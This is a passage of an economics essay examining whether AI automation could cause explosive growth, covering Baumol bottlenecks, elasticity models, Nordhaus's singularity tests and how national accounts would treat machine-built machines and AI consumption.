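In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, objects that the early data are too poor to support any such model. He traced Kremer's population figures for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. De Long's series relies on these figures too. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so it could have been a single transition.

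An error in one ancient population estimate could reverse the older trend. In Kremer's figures, population growth sped up from about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, 50% more than his figure of 170 million, the first rate would still be about 0.04%, but the second would fall to 0.03%, and growth would have slowed.

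Hanson's growth modes have the same weakness. One of their early data points is an estimate of half a million people between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC. Roodman noticed that the area and population density behind this estimate multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BC, so if the higher figure were right, the hunting era would have had no overall growth for several hundred thousand years.

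In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that the figure for AD 1 might be off by a factor of two or more. But discarding the weak data also removes some of the evidence against steady acceleration, and Christiano thought the better data since 1500 fit that pattern well. Garfinkel mainly disputes the stronger claim that growth rises in direct proportion to output, which would make $B$ equal to 1, though Roodman's equation goes to infinity for any $B$ above zero if output is large enough.

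This dispute is mostly about missing evidence, not about how to add up different goods, so better archaeology could settle it without anyone choosing a base year. For now, history supports the claim that growth can jump, but it is only weak evidence about whether another jump is due.

### Whether the old yardstick would work again

De Long's rule for inferring income from population has already stopped working. The rule assumes $1,165 of income for each percentage point of population growth, so the average income in 2000 would imply that the population was growing about 5% a year. The actual rate in De Long's figures was about 1.7%, because families had fewer children as they became richer. If automation raised incomes another thousandfold while population barely changed, population figures would miss nearly all of the growth in income.

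But Malthus's argument might apply to machines. If their owners kept building more until each one earned only enough to cover its running costs, extra output would again mainly produce more workers, and the number of machines could serve as a measure of output, as the number of people once did. But a person in 1500 needed about as much food as a person in AD 1 and could do about as much work with it, while machines have changed much faster. If a dollar buys 16 times as much AI each year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate, the number of machines in one year would be a poor guide to what the same number could do in the next.

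## Whether spending would move to what grows slowly

Factories could double the number of robots every month and barely raise measured growth if people spent nearly all their money on things that robots could not make more of. Economists who expect modest growth from very capable machines most often cite this shift in spending. The size of the shift depends on how readily people substitute one thing for another and on how much stays scarce.

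### The Baumol effect in two sectors

A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. Concert halls still have to pay players enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so tickets become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying tickets anyway, concerts take a growing share of spending, which is known as the Baumol effect.

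Whether spending would move to slow-growing goods depends on how readily buyers swap one good for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which they increase their purchases of one good relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is below 1, buyers increase their relative purchases of the cheaper good by a smaller percentage than its relative price falls, so spending moves to the good that stays scarce. If σ is above 1, spending moves to the cheaper good. If σ is exactly 1, each good's share of spending stays the same.

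Suppose people spend half their money on machine-made goods, whose quantity grows by 30% a year, and half on personal services, which grow by 1%. Measured growth starts at 15.5% in every case and then diverges:

| Years later | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 15.5% | 19.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 15.5% | 27.8% |

In the first column, the quantity of machine-made goods rises 190-fold in 20 years but total output rises only 2.4-fold.

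Growth is slow in the first column because people gain little from more machine-made goods when they cannot get more services. Bad measurement does not cause the slowdown. Tastes with a constant elasticity are homothetic, so chained growth is well defined here.

### Tasks that machines cannot yet do

Production can have the same bottleneck, because making a product usually involves many tasks, all of them necessary. In a 2018 model, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, the model allows explosive growth if AI automates research under certain conditions, but it also allows growth to stay limited when nearly everything is automated, because a few essential tasks are hard to improve.

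Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers on this kind of bottleneck with a simple model. Machines supply practically unlimited work on most tasks, and the workers they displace move to the fraction $f$ that machines cannot do. Written in terms of σ, which here measures how well one task can stand in for another, output rises by a factor of:

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If people keep a tenth of all tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. The model gives these results for other values:

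| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million-fold | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 1 million-fold | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 4,100-fold | 128-fold | 8-fold |

For comparison, they cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. That is a different quantity from the elasticity between tasks, so it is only a rough guide to which column applies.

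These are one-off rises in output, and the growth rate depends on how long they take. With σ at 0.5, output is proportional to $1/f^2$. If machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, $f$ would fall by 1% and output would grow by about 2%. After 300 years machines would do 95% of all tasks, and growth would still be about 2%.

But if machines took over 1% of the original tasks every year, each step would remove a larger share of the tasks that remained. Growth would be 2% in the first year, 4% when half the tasks were left, 23% at a tenth and 56% at a twentieth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth to come late in this way. They note that a 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years would average only 12% a year, which is not explosive, but they think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. Over 35 years, the same rise would average 30% a year.

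The least favourable case in the table is harder to dismiss. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that people might keep a quarter of all tasks if AI remained too unreliable to work without supervision. They accept that this could well prevent explosive growth if σ were about a third. Elsewhere they argue that the same eightfold rise would be enough for explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade. An eightfold rise over ten years averages 23% a year, so it would have to happen within about eight years to average 30%.

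Assuming unlimited machine work also inflates the results. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation with a much smaller effect, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over 20 years, that would add 0.9 percentage points a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's kind of model gives the same 19% if σ is 0.2 and the displaced workers do nothing else. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by 138%, and it would quadruple if σ were also raised to 0.5. The estimates therefore differ largely because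 of their assumptions about how much the remaining tasks limit output and whether people can move into them.

### Goods in fixed supply

Full automation would remove the bottleneck of unautomated tasks, but it would not create more land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so output could grow 67-fold even if it needed land in fixed proportion. They round this to a hundredfold. Like Shulman, they estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold. They conclude that growth could still be explosive if the transition took 20 years or less. But a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, and a 67-fold rise averages 23%, so growth would pass 30% only in the faster years.

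Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the risk of a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the farming era, and in that time one bottleneck appeared, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. Applying a standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events to this record gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates tenfold. A single case is weak evidence, and they settle on a much lower figure after looking at land, energy and capital individually.

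The effect of scarce land on growth depends again on the elasticity. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, concentrate on the middle case, in which σ is 1 and natural resources always earn the same share of income. Long-run growth is then:

$$g = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $g_A$ is the rate at which technology improves, and $\alpha$ is the share of income earned by everything that investment can increase. Today that is mainly capital, which earns about a third of income, so growth is 1.5 times $g_A$. If machines could also replace workers, $\alpha$ would rise to about 95%, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Growth would then be 20 times $g_A$, and the rate of technological improvement that now produces 2% growth would produce about 27%.

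If σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and natural resources, were below 1, the share of income going to natural resources would rise towards 100% as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually stall. Today's 5% share does not rule this out, because it reflects how scarce land is relative to the machines that exist now. Trammell and Korinek still think natural resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future, partly because their share is not appreciably rising.

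Some goods in fixed supply could slow measured growth without limiting production. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and fast travel routes, such as restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets. A shortage of beaches would not stop factories from making robots, and it would hold down GDP growth only if people spent a growing share of their money on beaches.

That spending counts towards GDP only when it buys newly produced goods or services. Beach house rents and museum ticket sales count every year, but reselling an old painting adds only the dealer's fee. Billionaires could therefore bid up the prices of old masters enormously without giving the paintings much weight in GDP.

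### Goods valued because a person made them

Chess programs have long played better than any human, but people still pay to watch human champions. If buyers felt the same way about teachers, therapists or priests, machines could not take over that work however capable they became.

Erdil and Besiroglu also apply their formula to this case. They think people would insist on a human for perhaps 5% to 10% of today's tasks, and they take 0.7 as a realistic elasticity between these services and everything else. Output would then rise by a factor of between 2,000 and 20,000. They compare this with growth since the Industrial Revolution, but in De Long's two series world output rose only 59-fold and 234-fold between 1800 and 2000.

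Much of the predicted rise comes from people changing jobs. If workers left automated industries until ten times as many people were providing human services, those services would expand tenfold. That shift could happen only once, and afterwards the services could grow only as fast as the population or the skill of the people providing them. If σ was below 1, total growth would fall towards that rate.

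People may also be less attached to human workers than they think. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that once the technology was mature, a robot nanny could be available all day and night, learn from experience with millions of children, never lose patience and give expert medical help in an emergency. It would also be far cheaper. If incomes were fairly equal, paying for an hour of human childcare would take parents about an hour of work for somebody else. Shulman doubts that many would choose this to get worse care.

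This argument is strong for services that people buy for their results, but weaker for chess, where the audience is partly paying for a human player. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people will stay in demand for sport, the arts, religious services, AI oversight and childcare, though Shulman expects robots to take over childcare.

They add that horses and sailboats lost most of their work to engines, but total real spending on them has never come close to zero. Steady spending on human services would not hold back a fast-growing economy, though, because it would become a smaller share of total spending. The Baumol effect requires that share to rise, and Trammell and Korinek point out that we cannot predict from theory how expensive such old-fashioned services will be.

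### Whether powerful technologies vanish from GDP

Adair Turner (2025), in *AI Will Not Supercharge GDP*, argues that AI could change society profoundly and still leave growth about where it is. Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority from 2008 to 2012, expects much of AI's power to go into contests where the rivals' efforts cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage. Marketing departments can waste AI's power in the same way. Only one side can win a lawsuit, so victory is in effect another good in fixed supply.

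Other benefits would be so cheap that they would add little to GDP. Turner concludes that "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." Turner imagines a drug, created with AI's help by 2070, that gives everyone a century of perfect health. Because automated factories would make it with cheap fusion power, it would account for almost none of world GDP.

This is right about the drug's eventual share of spending, but the drug can still add a lot to growth before its price falls. Suppose it takes 5% of spending while it is under patent and the number of doses doubles every year. It then adds five percentage points a year to real growth. When the patent expires and the price collapses, further doses add almost nothing, but real GDP keeps the earlier gains because people are still taking as much of the drug as before. Growth would stay ordinary throughout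 only if most of the powerful technologies became cheap before people had spent much on them.

Arithmetic comes close to Turner's pattern. Shulman observes in the 80,000 Hours interview that "computer" was once a job for people. Machines now do billions of times as many calculations, but these are not worth billions of times what the human computers earned, because other inputs did not keep up. In the past, each doubling of computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. Shulman expects each doubling to at least double revenue once computers can do most kinds of work, because other inputs would no longer limit the value of extra computing.

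Farming is a more encouraging precedent. Most of the world's workers farmed in 1800, but only a few per cent of workers in rich countries do so today. Food's share of spending shrank as farms became more productive, as the Baumol effect predicts, yet British GDP per head has risen about 15-fold since 1800. Growth continued because people used the money they saved on food to buy manufactured goods, whose production was also improving quickly. An automated economy would repeat this history only if spending moved next to something whose output machines could increase quickly.

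### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

If machines were about to take over production and speed up growth, some economic data should change beforehand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) proposed six tests for such changes. An economic singularity here means a point after which growth rises rapidly because improvements in computing spread through the whole economy.

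The tests come from a model in which machines and workers are good substitutes. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* quotes a simulation in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

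Nordhaus found that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing instead of rising. He concluded that the singularity was "not near", which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises as not before 2100.

A tracker at Stanford now updates this exercise every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the tests:

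| Nordhaus's sign of a singularity | Stanford's treatment |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Left out because it is hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Kept |
| Capital rises relative to output | Left out because it could move either way |
| Information capital's share rises | Kept |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded | Left out for now because regular data are lacking |

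The tracker also includes other indicators, such as interest rates, energy use and output growth. In June 2026 the lab rated seven of the 12 indicators as neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. It rated three as mild evidence of a takeoff and two as strong evidence, but saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

The two results rated strong are less impressive than they sound. The lab simulates how each indicator would have varied if its trend had stopped in 2010, and calls the evidence strong if the actual figure is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations. An indicator can pass this test just by continuing to rise after 2010. Both indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing long upward trends that began before modern AI.

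A more direct test for self-copying machines is the share of the price of electronics that goes to capital, counting every supplier along the chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work. According to the tracker, the share is flat or falling slightly.

In an automated economy with a strong Baumol effect, output growth would look ordinary, so growth alone would not show that the economy had been automated. Income shares would be a better guide. Wages should take a growing share of income if spending moved to human services, and rents should if it moved to land and beaches. So far capital's share has been rising, while natural resources earn a small and steady share. Neither shift has begun, but neither would be expected until machine-made goods were far more plentiful than they are now.

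### What economists and forecasters expect

Economists' forecasts imply that fast-growing goods will have only a small weight in GDP. Yet the 69 economists who answered *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026 gave, on average, a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

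Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the survey team's figures for a scenario where AI advances extremely fast by 2030. By 2050, the US economy would be growing 3.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025. Only 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs, and the richest tenth would own 80% of all wealth.

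If machine-made goods grew by 30% a year and everything else by 2%, the economy would grow by 3.5% only if machine-made goods took about 5% of spending. A strong Baumol effect could keep their share that low. Slow adoption could also hold growth to 3.5%, without any Baumol effect, by keeping machine-made goods from growing by 30%. We therefore can't tell from the forecast which of the two the economists had in mind.

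Specialists disagree even when they assume far more automation. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu sees a 65% chance that, once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, growth would run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. The economist Matt Clancy puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and thinks any explosive growth would probably be near the bottom of the explosive range.

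Trammell gives a 50% chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, which lies between these. The one-in-three chance of a lasting bottleneck in fixed supply accounts for most of that 50%. The rest includes the possibility that spending shifts towards new goods that machines multiply slowly. A peak counts only if it lasts long enough for output to grow tenfold.

Trammell also points out that governments could remove several of these bottlenecks by banning paid human work and the renting of beaches and historical artefacts. People would then have to spend their money on things machines could multiply, and measured growth would rise sharply. But people would be worse off, because they could no longer buy the things they most wanted.

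## What counts as output when machines do most of the producing

A fully automated economy could devote most of its resources to machines that build more machines, and only a few to things that people eat, wear or enjoy. Today the final buyer of a good is a household, a government or a firm that invests, and the firm usually invests so that it can soon sell something to households or governments. If the delay between investment and those sales became very long, measured growth would depend heavily on accounting rules that make little difference now.

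### Investment or an intermediate step

Investment goods differ from intermediate goods in how long they last. A draft of the latest international accounting standard, in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), describes intermediate goods as those that producers transform or entirely use up within the accounting period.

GDP counts equipment as investment only if it lasts more than a year, a rule that would give odd results if robots became obsolete within months. Suppose a firm buys $100 of new robots in January and uses them to make $120 of consumer goods by December. GDP is $120 if the robots wear out after 11 months, because they count as intermediate inputs, but $220 if they last 13 months, because they count as investment, even though people receive the same goods in both cases.

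Subtracting wear and tear removes most of the gap. The 13-month robots lose twelve-thirteenths of their value during the year, which leaves net output of about $128. According to the draft, value added should be net, because wear and tear is a cost of production. Statisticians still publish gross figures, partly because wear and tear is hard to measure and partly out of habit. They also make exceptions to the time rule where they can't apply it. Singh (2025) explains that all data that firms produce for their own use count as investment, though firms probably use some of them up within a year.

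Even net output includes every addition to the stock of machines. Barro (2021) argues in *Double Counting of Investment* that the accounts therefore count investment twice, once when a firm buys a machine and again when the machine's earnings add to later output. Kuznets had held that only consumption goods are final. Barro proposes a measure called permanent income, which subtracts from GDP depreciation and the investment needed to keep capital growing at the economy's long-run rate. In a VoxEU summary, *double counting investment*, he estimates that GDP overstates the resources available for consumption by 28%.

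Faster growth would widen the gap between GDP and Barro's measure. An economy might have a GDP of 100 and capital worth 300, of which 5% wears out each year. If it grows by 2% a year, Barro's method subtracts 7% of the capital (5% for wear and 2% for growth), or 21, and leaves 79. If it grows by 20%, the method subtracts 25%, or 75, and leaves 25. GDP correctly measures production as 100 in both cases, but in the second, three-quarters of that production only maintains and expands the capital.

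The choice also affects a common sign of automation. By Barro's figures, capital earns about 40% of GDP but only 16% of permanent income.

### An economy that mostly builds machines

A constructed example shows how far the possible answers can spread. In this invented economy, people consume goods worth 80 and firms spend 20 on building machines. Consumption grows by 3% a year, while the number of machines built doubles every year. With each part weighted by its share of spending at the start of the year, growth in the first year is:

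$$0.80 \times 3\% + 0.20 \times 100\% = 22.4\%$$

Growth in the second year depends on how the price of machines has changed relative to consumer goods. If the relative price has held, machine-building is now worth 40 out of a total of 122.4, or 33%, and growth rises to about 35%. If it has halved, twice as many machines are worth the same 20 as before, so their share is still just under 20% and growth is about 22%.

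| Year | Growth if machine prices hold | Growth if machine prices halve yearly | Growth in people's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 21.9% | 3% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 21.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 18.6% | 3% |

After ten years, output has risen 206-fold if machine prices stayed the same and 6.4-fold if they halved every year. People consume 34% more in both cases.

The 3% measures how quickly people's purchases are growing. The yearly doubling measures how quickly industry is expanding its capacity to build machines, and it can be calculated without prices. The 35% and the 22% both measure growth in production as a whole, with each part weighted by what buyers pay for it. They differ because a machine is worth half as many consumer goods in one case as in the other.

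Under Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 30% annual growth, this economy would count as explosive from the second year if machine prices stayed the same, but would never count as explosive if they halved. BEA's formula, which also uses end-of-year prices, would lower even the first year's growth figure to 18% if prices halved during that year.

It also matters why consumption grows so slowly. If the machines could switch to making consumer goods at any time, people are choosing to wait, and the growing stock of machines is a fair guide to how much they could consume later. This resembles Trammell's simplest case of full automation, in which a robot would keep its price relative to whatever else the same effort could produce. But if the machines could only make more machines, they would pile up with little use, and their price should collapse.

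### Whose wants set the prices

A machine is worth what its owner expects to earn from it, which depends on what buyers will pay for its products. If it only makes other machines, its value depends on what those machines will earn. The chain has to end in something people want for its own sake, even if they will not buy it for decades. Prices in a machine economy would therefore depend on guesses about demand far in the future. If those guesses changed, machine-building's share of GDP would change too, even if every factory kept producing the same things in the same amounts.

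Buyers with more money have more influence on prices, so measured growth depends partly on who is rich when a good becomes plentiful. Automation could change who is rich by moving income from workers to the owners of machines. Suppose the owners want only spacecraft and everyone else wants only food. Spacecraft production doubles in a year and food production stays the same. If the owners do 90% of the spending, measured growth is 90%. If a tax reduces their share of spending to half, measured growth is 50%, even though the economy produces the same amount of both goods as it would without the tax.

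### Whether an AI system could be a consumer

The national accounts do not count machines as consumers. By convention, companies other than the central bank have no final consumption, so anything an AI company buys is either an input or an investment. The electricity that runs its models is an input, like a bakery's flour. A United Nations outline for the new standard's chapter on digital products treats AI as a special type of software, which makes it an asset.

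The standard does have a test for a similar problem, classifying what employers give their workers. Protective clothing is an intermediate input because workers need it to do the job. A car that an employee uses mostly outside work is pay in kind because the employee chooses to use it for personal wants. Moving an item from one category to the other changes GDP.

By this test, a model's electricity and chips look like protective clothing, since the model cannot work without them. An AI system that earned money and spent it on its own wants would be more like the employee with the car. Statisticians would then have to decide whether those wants counted, because the draft mentions only the needs and wants of households and the community.

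Whether to count AI's inputs as consumption or as a business cost would hardly matter at present. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the US AI sector spent $11.9 billion on electricity in 2025, so reclassifying all of it as consumption would raise GDP by about 0.04%. In Hanson's economy of emulated brains, the decision could matter more than the choice of price index. If an emulated brain counts as a person, the computer time it rents for its own leisure is household consumption, but if it counts as equipment, the same rent is a business cost. Korinek and McKelvey expect that as AI improves, it will become harder to distinguish capital from an agent that produces things. They leave the question open in their "AI GDP", which treats AI as a separate economy that trades with people.

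Production in the accounts also requires people. The draft excludes any purely natural process without human involvement or direction, so fish farming counts as production but the growth of wild fish in international waters does not. The French statistics office Insee makes the same exclusion in its definition, *Production (national accounts)*.

A fully automated factory's output still counts as long as some organisation owns the factory and is responsible for it. But Trammell pointed out in the interview with Epoch AI that if a product's entire supply chain used no labour, machines would go on making it even if everyone on Earth died. Under the standard's definition, measured output would then fall to zero. This is sensible for a measure of the human economy, but it means GDP can't measure what machines produce outside human control.

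### Energy and computing capacity

Physical measures avoid these disputes about buyers. A joule is the same in every year, so a total in joules needs no base year and does not depend on how the economy reached it. Energy use is therefore a good measure of the physical scale of a civilisation.

Energy use does not measure what the energy is worth to anyone. Replacing the electric bulbs of 1883 with the compact fluorescent bulbs of 1992 would give a household 26 times as much light for the same energy. Energy use would rise if firms heated empty warehouses.

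Computing capacity is closer to what an AI economy produces, because it limits how much machine thinking can take place. It is also fairly easy to check. Korinek and McKelvey compared their estimate of US capacity with separate data on chip sales, and the two broadly agreed. But a count of calculations leaves out improvements in chips' memory and in the connections between them. It also leaves out improvements in the software that runs on them. Their figures for the same sector over the same two years show how much these choices matter:

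| US AI sector | Rise from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spending on electricity | 5.2-fold |
| Spending on computing | 5.9-fold |
| Physical computing capacity | 9.8-fold |
| Output adjusted for quality | about 570-fold |

The slowest and fastest measures differ by a factor of about 110. Even the last row doesn't show how much people gained, since it relies on test scores. Korinek and McKelvey note that users may run powerful models on simple tasks, or on tasks where AI helps only slightly. Computing capacity also doesn't measure the supply of houses, food or robots, so an economy could have plenty of computing capacity and still be short of other things.

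### Consumption per person

Counting only what people consume solves the problem of machines making machines. In the constructed example, this measure gives 3% whatever happens to the price of machines.

Counting only consumption doesn't solve the index problem. People still consume many different goods, and statisticians still have to weight them. Trammell's example of food and string quartets contains no investment, yet measured growth falls when people invent something they like.

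Average consumption can also hide who is consuming. If 100 people each consume one unit and one person's consumption then rises to 101, the average doubles while the other 99 people gain nothing. The median would not change, but neither measure would include a vast build-up of military robots, which could matter more to people's future than anything they bought that year.

### Interest rates and the value of a life

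Trammell and Jones try to measure how well off people are without adding up goods. They start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If workers accept $1,000 less a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 lower risk of dying, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million. The US Department of Transportation used a VSL of $13.7 million in 2024.

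Someone who dies loses all the well-being that the rest of life would have brought. Call this lifetime utility $W$, and let $u'$ be the extra utility from having one more dollar to spend. Dividing $W$ by $u'$ converts it to dollars, so:

$$\text{VSL} = \frac{W}{u'} \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad W = \text{VSL} \times u'$$

Nobody can observe $u'$ directly, but interest rates provide evidence of how it changes. A dollar saved at interest rate $i$ grows to $1+i$ dollars in a year. People who are content with how much they save must value that larger sum next year as much as the dollar they gave up. If they discount future well-being at a rate $\rho$, an extra dollar must be losing usefulness at a rate of about $i - \rho$ a year. Growth in lifetime utility is then:

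$$g_W = g_{\text{VSL}} + \rho - i$$

Trammell and Jones find that the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the United States grew by 6.0% a year from 1940 to 2024. They assume a utility discount rate $\rho$ of 1% and use an average interest rate of 4.7%, which implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Another way of estimating the VSL gives a fivefold rise in lifetime utility. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to growth in real consumption, gives only about a doubling.

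The formula needs no price index, because inflation raises the growth rate of the value of a statistical life and the interest rate by the same amount, so it cancels out. New goods, cleaner air and greater freedom all count if they make people value their lives more. The formula therefore avoids the difficulty that makes GDP ambiguous over long periods.

Its weakness is that small changes in the inputs have large effects. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the result by one point a year. In their working paper, Trammell and Jones report that if the correct rate is four points above the rate on short-term US government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Their main series rises by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and falls by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024. Part of that contrast may arise because the estimates up to 1980 follow a single method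 for young men, while the 2024 figure is a government estimate for the whole population.

The VSL can also rise for reasons unrelated to how good life is. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell suggests that people may have become more afraid of death because they stopped believing in heaven, or may have come to see mining as more dangerous than they once did. Savers could also have been wrong about the future for decades. Trammell considers the result slight evidence for each of these explanations and for faster growth in well-being.

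Savers' mistakes would be a particular problem in a sudden transformation. For example, if the VSL rose by 30% in a year when the interest rate was 5% and $\rho$ was 1%, the index would rise by 26%. If savers had foreseen the boom, they would have wanted to borrow against their future wealth. The interest rate might then have been 25%, and the index would have risen by only 6%. Trammell argues that such surprises do not bias the estimate if savers' expectations are right on average, but full automation would happen only once, so errors about it would have no chance to average out.

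Automation could also remove the data used to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). Economists estimate it mainly by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs, which people would no longer have if machines did all the work. Researchers would have to rely on other choices, such as how much people paid for safer cars or homes. The index was also never meant to measure production, so it could stay flat even if production grew until machines covered the Moon.

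### Stating the forecast without GDP

Trammell suggests that GDP growth may be a fair proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing. Path dependence doesn't undermine this suggestion, because the order of events can also affect how wild the same overall change feels. But the suggestion assumes that people give more attention to what they spend more on, which is doubtful when most spending is on machines. In the constructed example, households might give little thought to the distant factories behind the 35%. Growth in their own consumption would probably be closer to what they felt.

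A forecaster could replace the single growth rate with several predictions, for example that the number of robots will double every year, that energy use will rise tenfold in a decade, and that the typical person's consumption will double in five years. Each could come true without the others. Shulman's forecast already largely takes this form, since it is about watts, chips and robots.

Restating a GDP forecast in terms of energy use can change how much growth it allows. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach Shulman's thousandfold limit for the Earth in about 26 years. If it doubled every month, it would take ten months. Real GDP has no such fixed limit, because people can go on finding more valuable uses for the same energy. A forecast of a century of explosive growth would therefore lose much of its meaning if restated in energy alone, unless it also predicted that industry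 would leave the planet.

A list of physical quantities also omits how much each one matters relative to the rest of the economy. Machine-building doubles every year in both columns of the constructed example, but overall growth in the tenth year is 99% in one and 19% in the other. The forecaster could fix this by also predicting machine-building's share of spending, which statisticians can calculate for a single year without comparing prices across decades. The quantities and shares together would be enough to calculate growth over a short period. The restated forecast would lose only the claim that output in 2060 will be a specific multiple of today's, which the index problem affects most.

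Measuring output by robots and energy works less well for Hanson, who defines output by how much people get of what they value. A forecast about robots and energy is easier to test, but it doesn't predict output in his sense, because robots could multiply without giving people anything they wanted.

Trammell describes another way to express the boldest forecasts, by comparing them with the history that would have happened without the automation. If machines could do everything people do 100 times as fast, ten years might bring the inventions and social changes that would otherwise have taken a thousand. This comparison needs no prices and conveys the full scale of the predicted change. But some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones however many machines work on them, and machines might take technology in a direction people never would have. Nobody could observe the slower thousand years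 either, so to make a testable prediction, forecasters would still have to name particular inventions and say when they would arrive.
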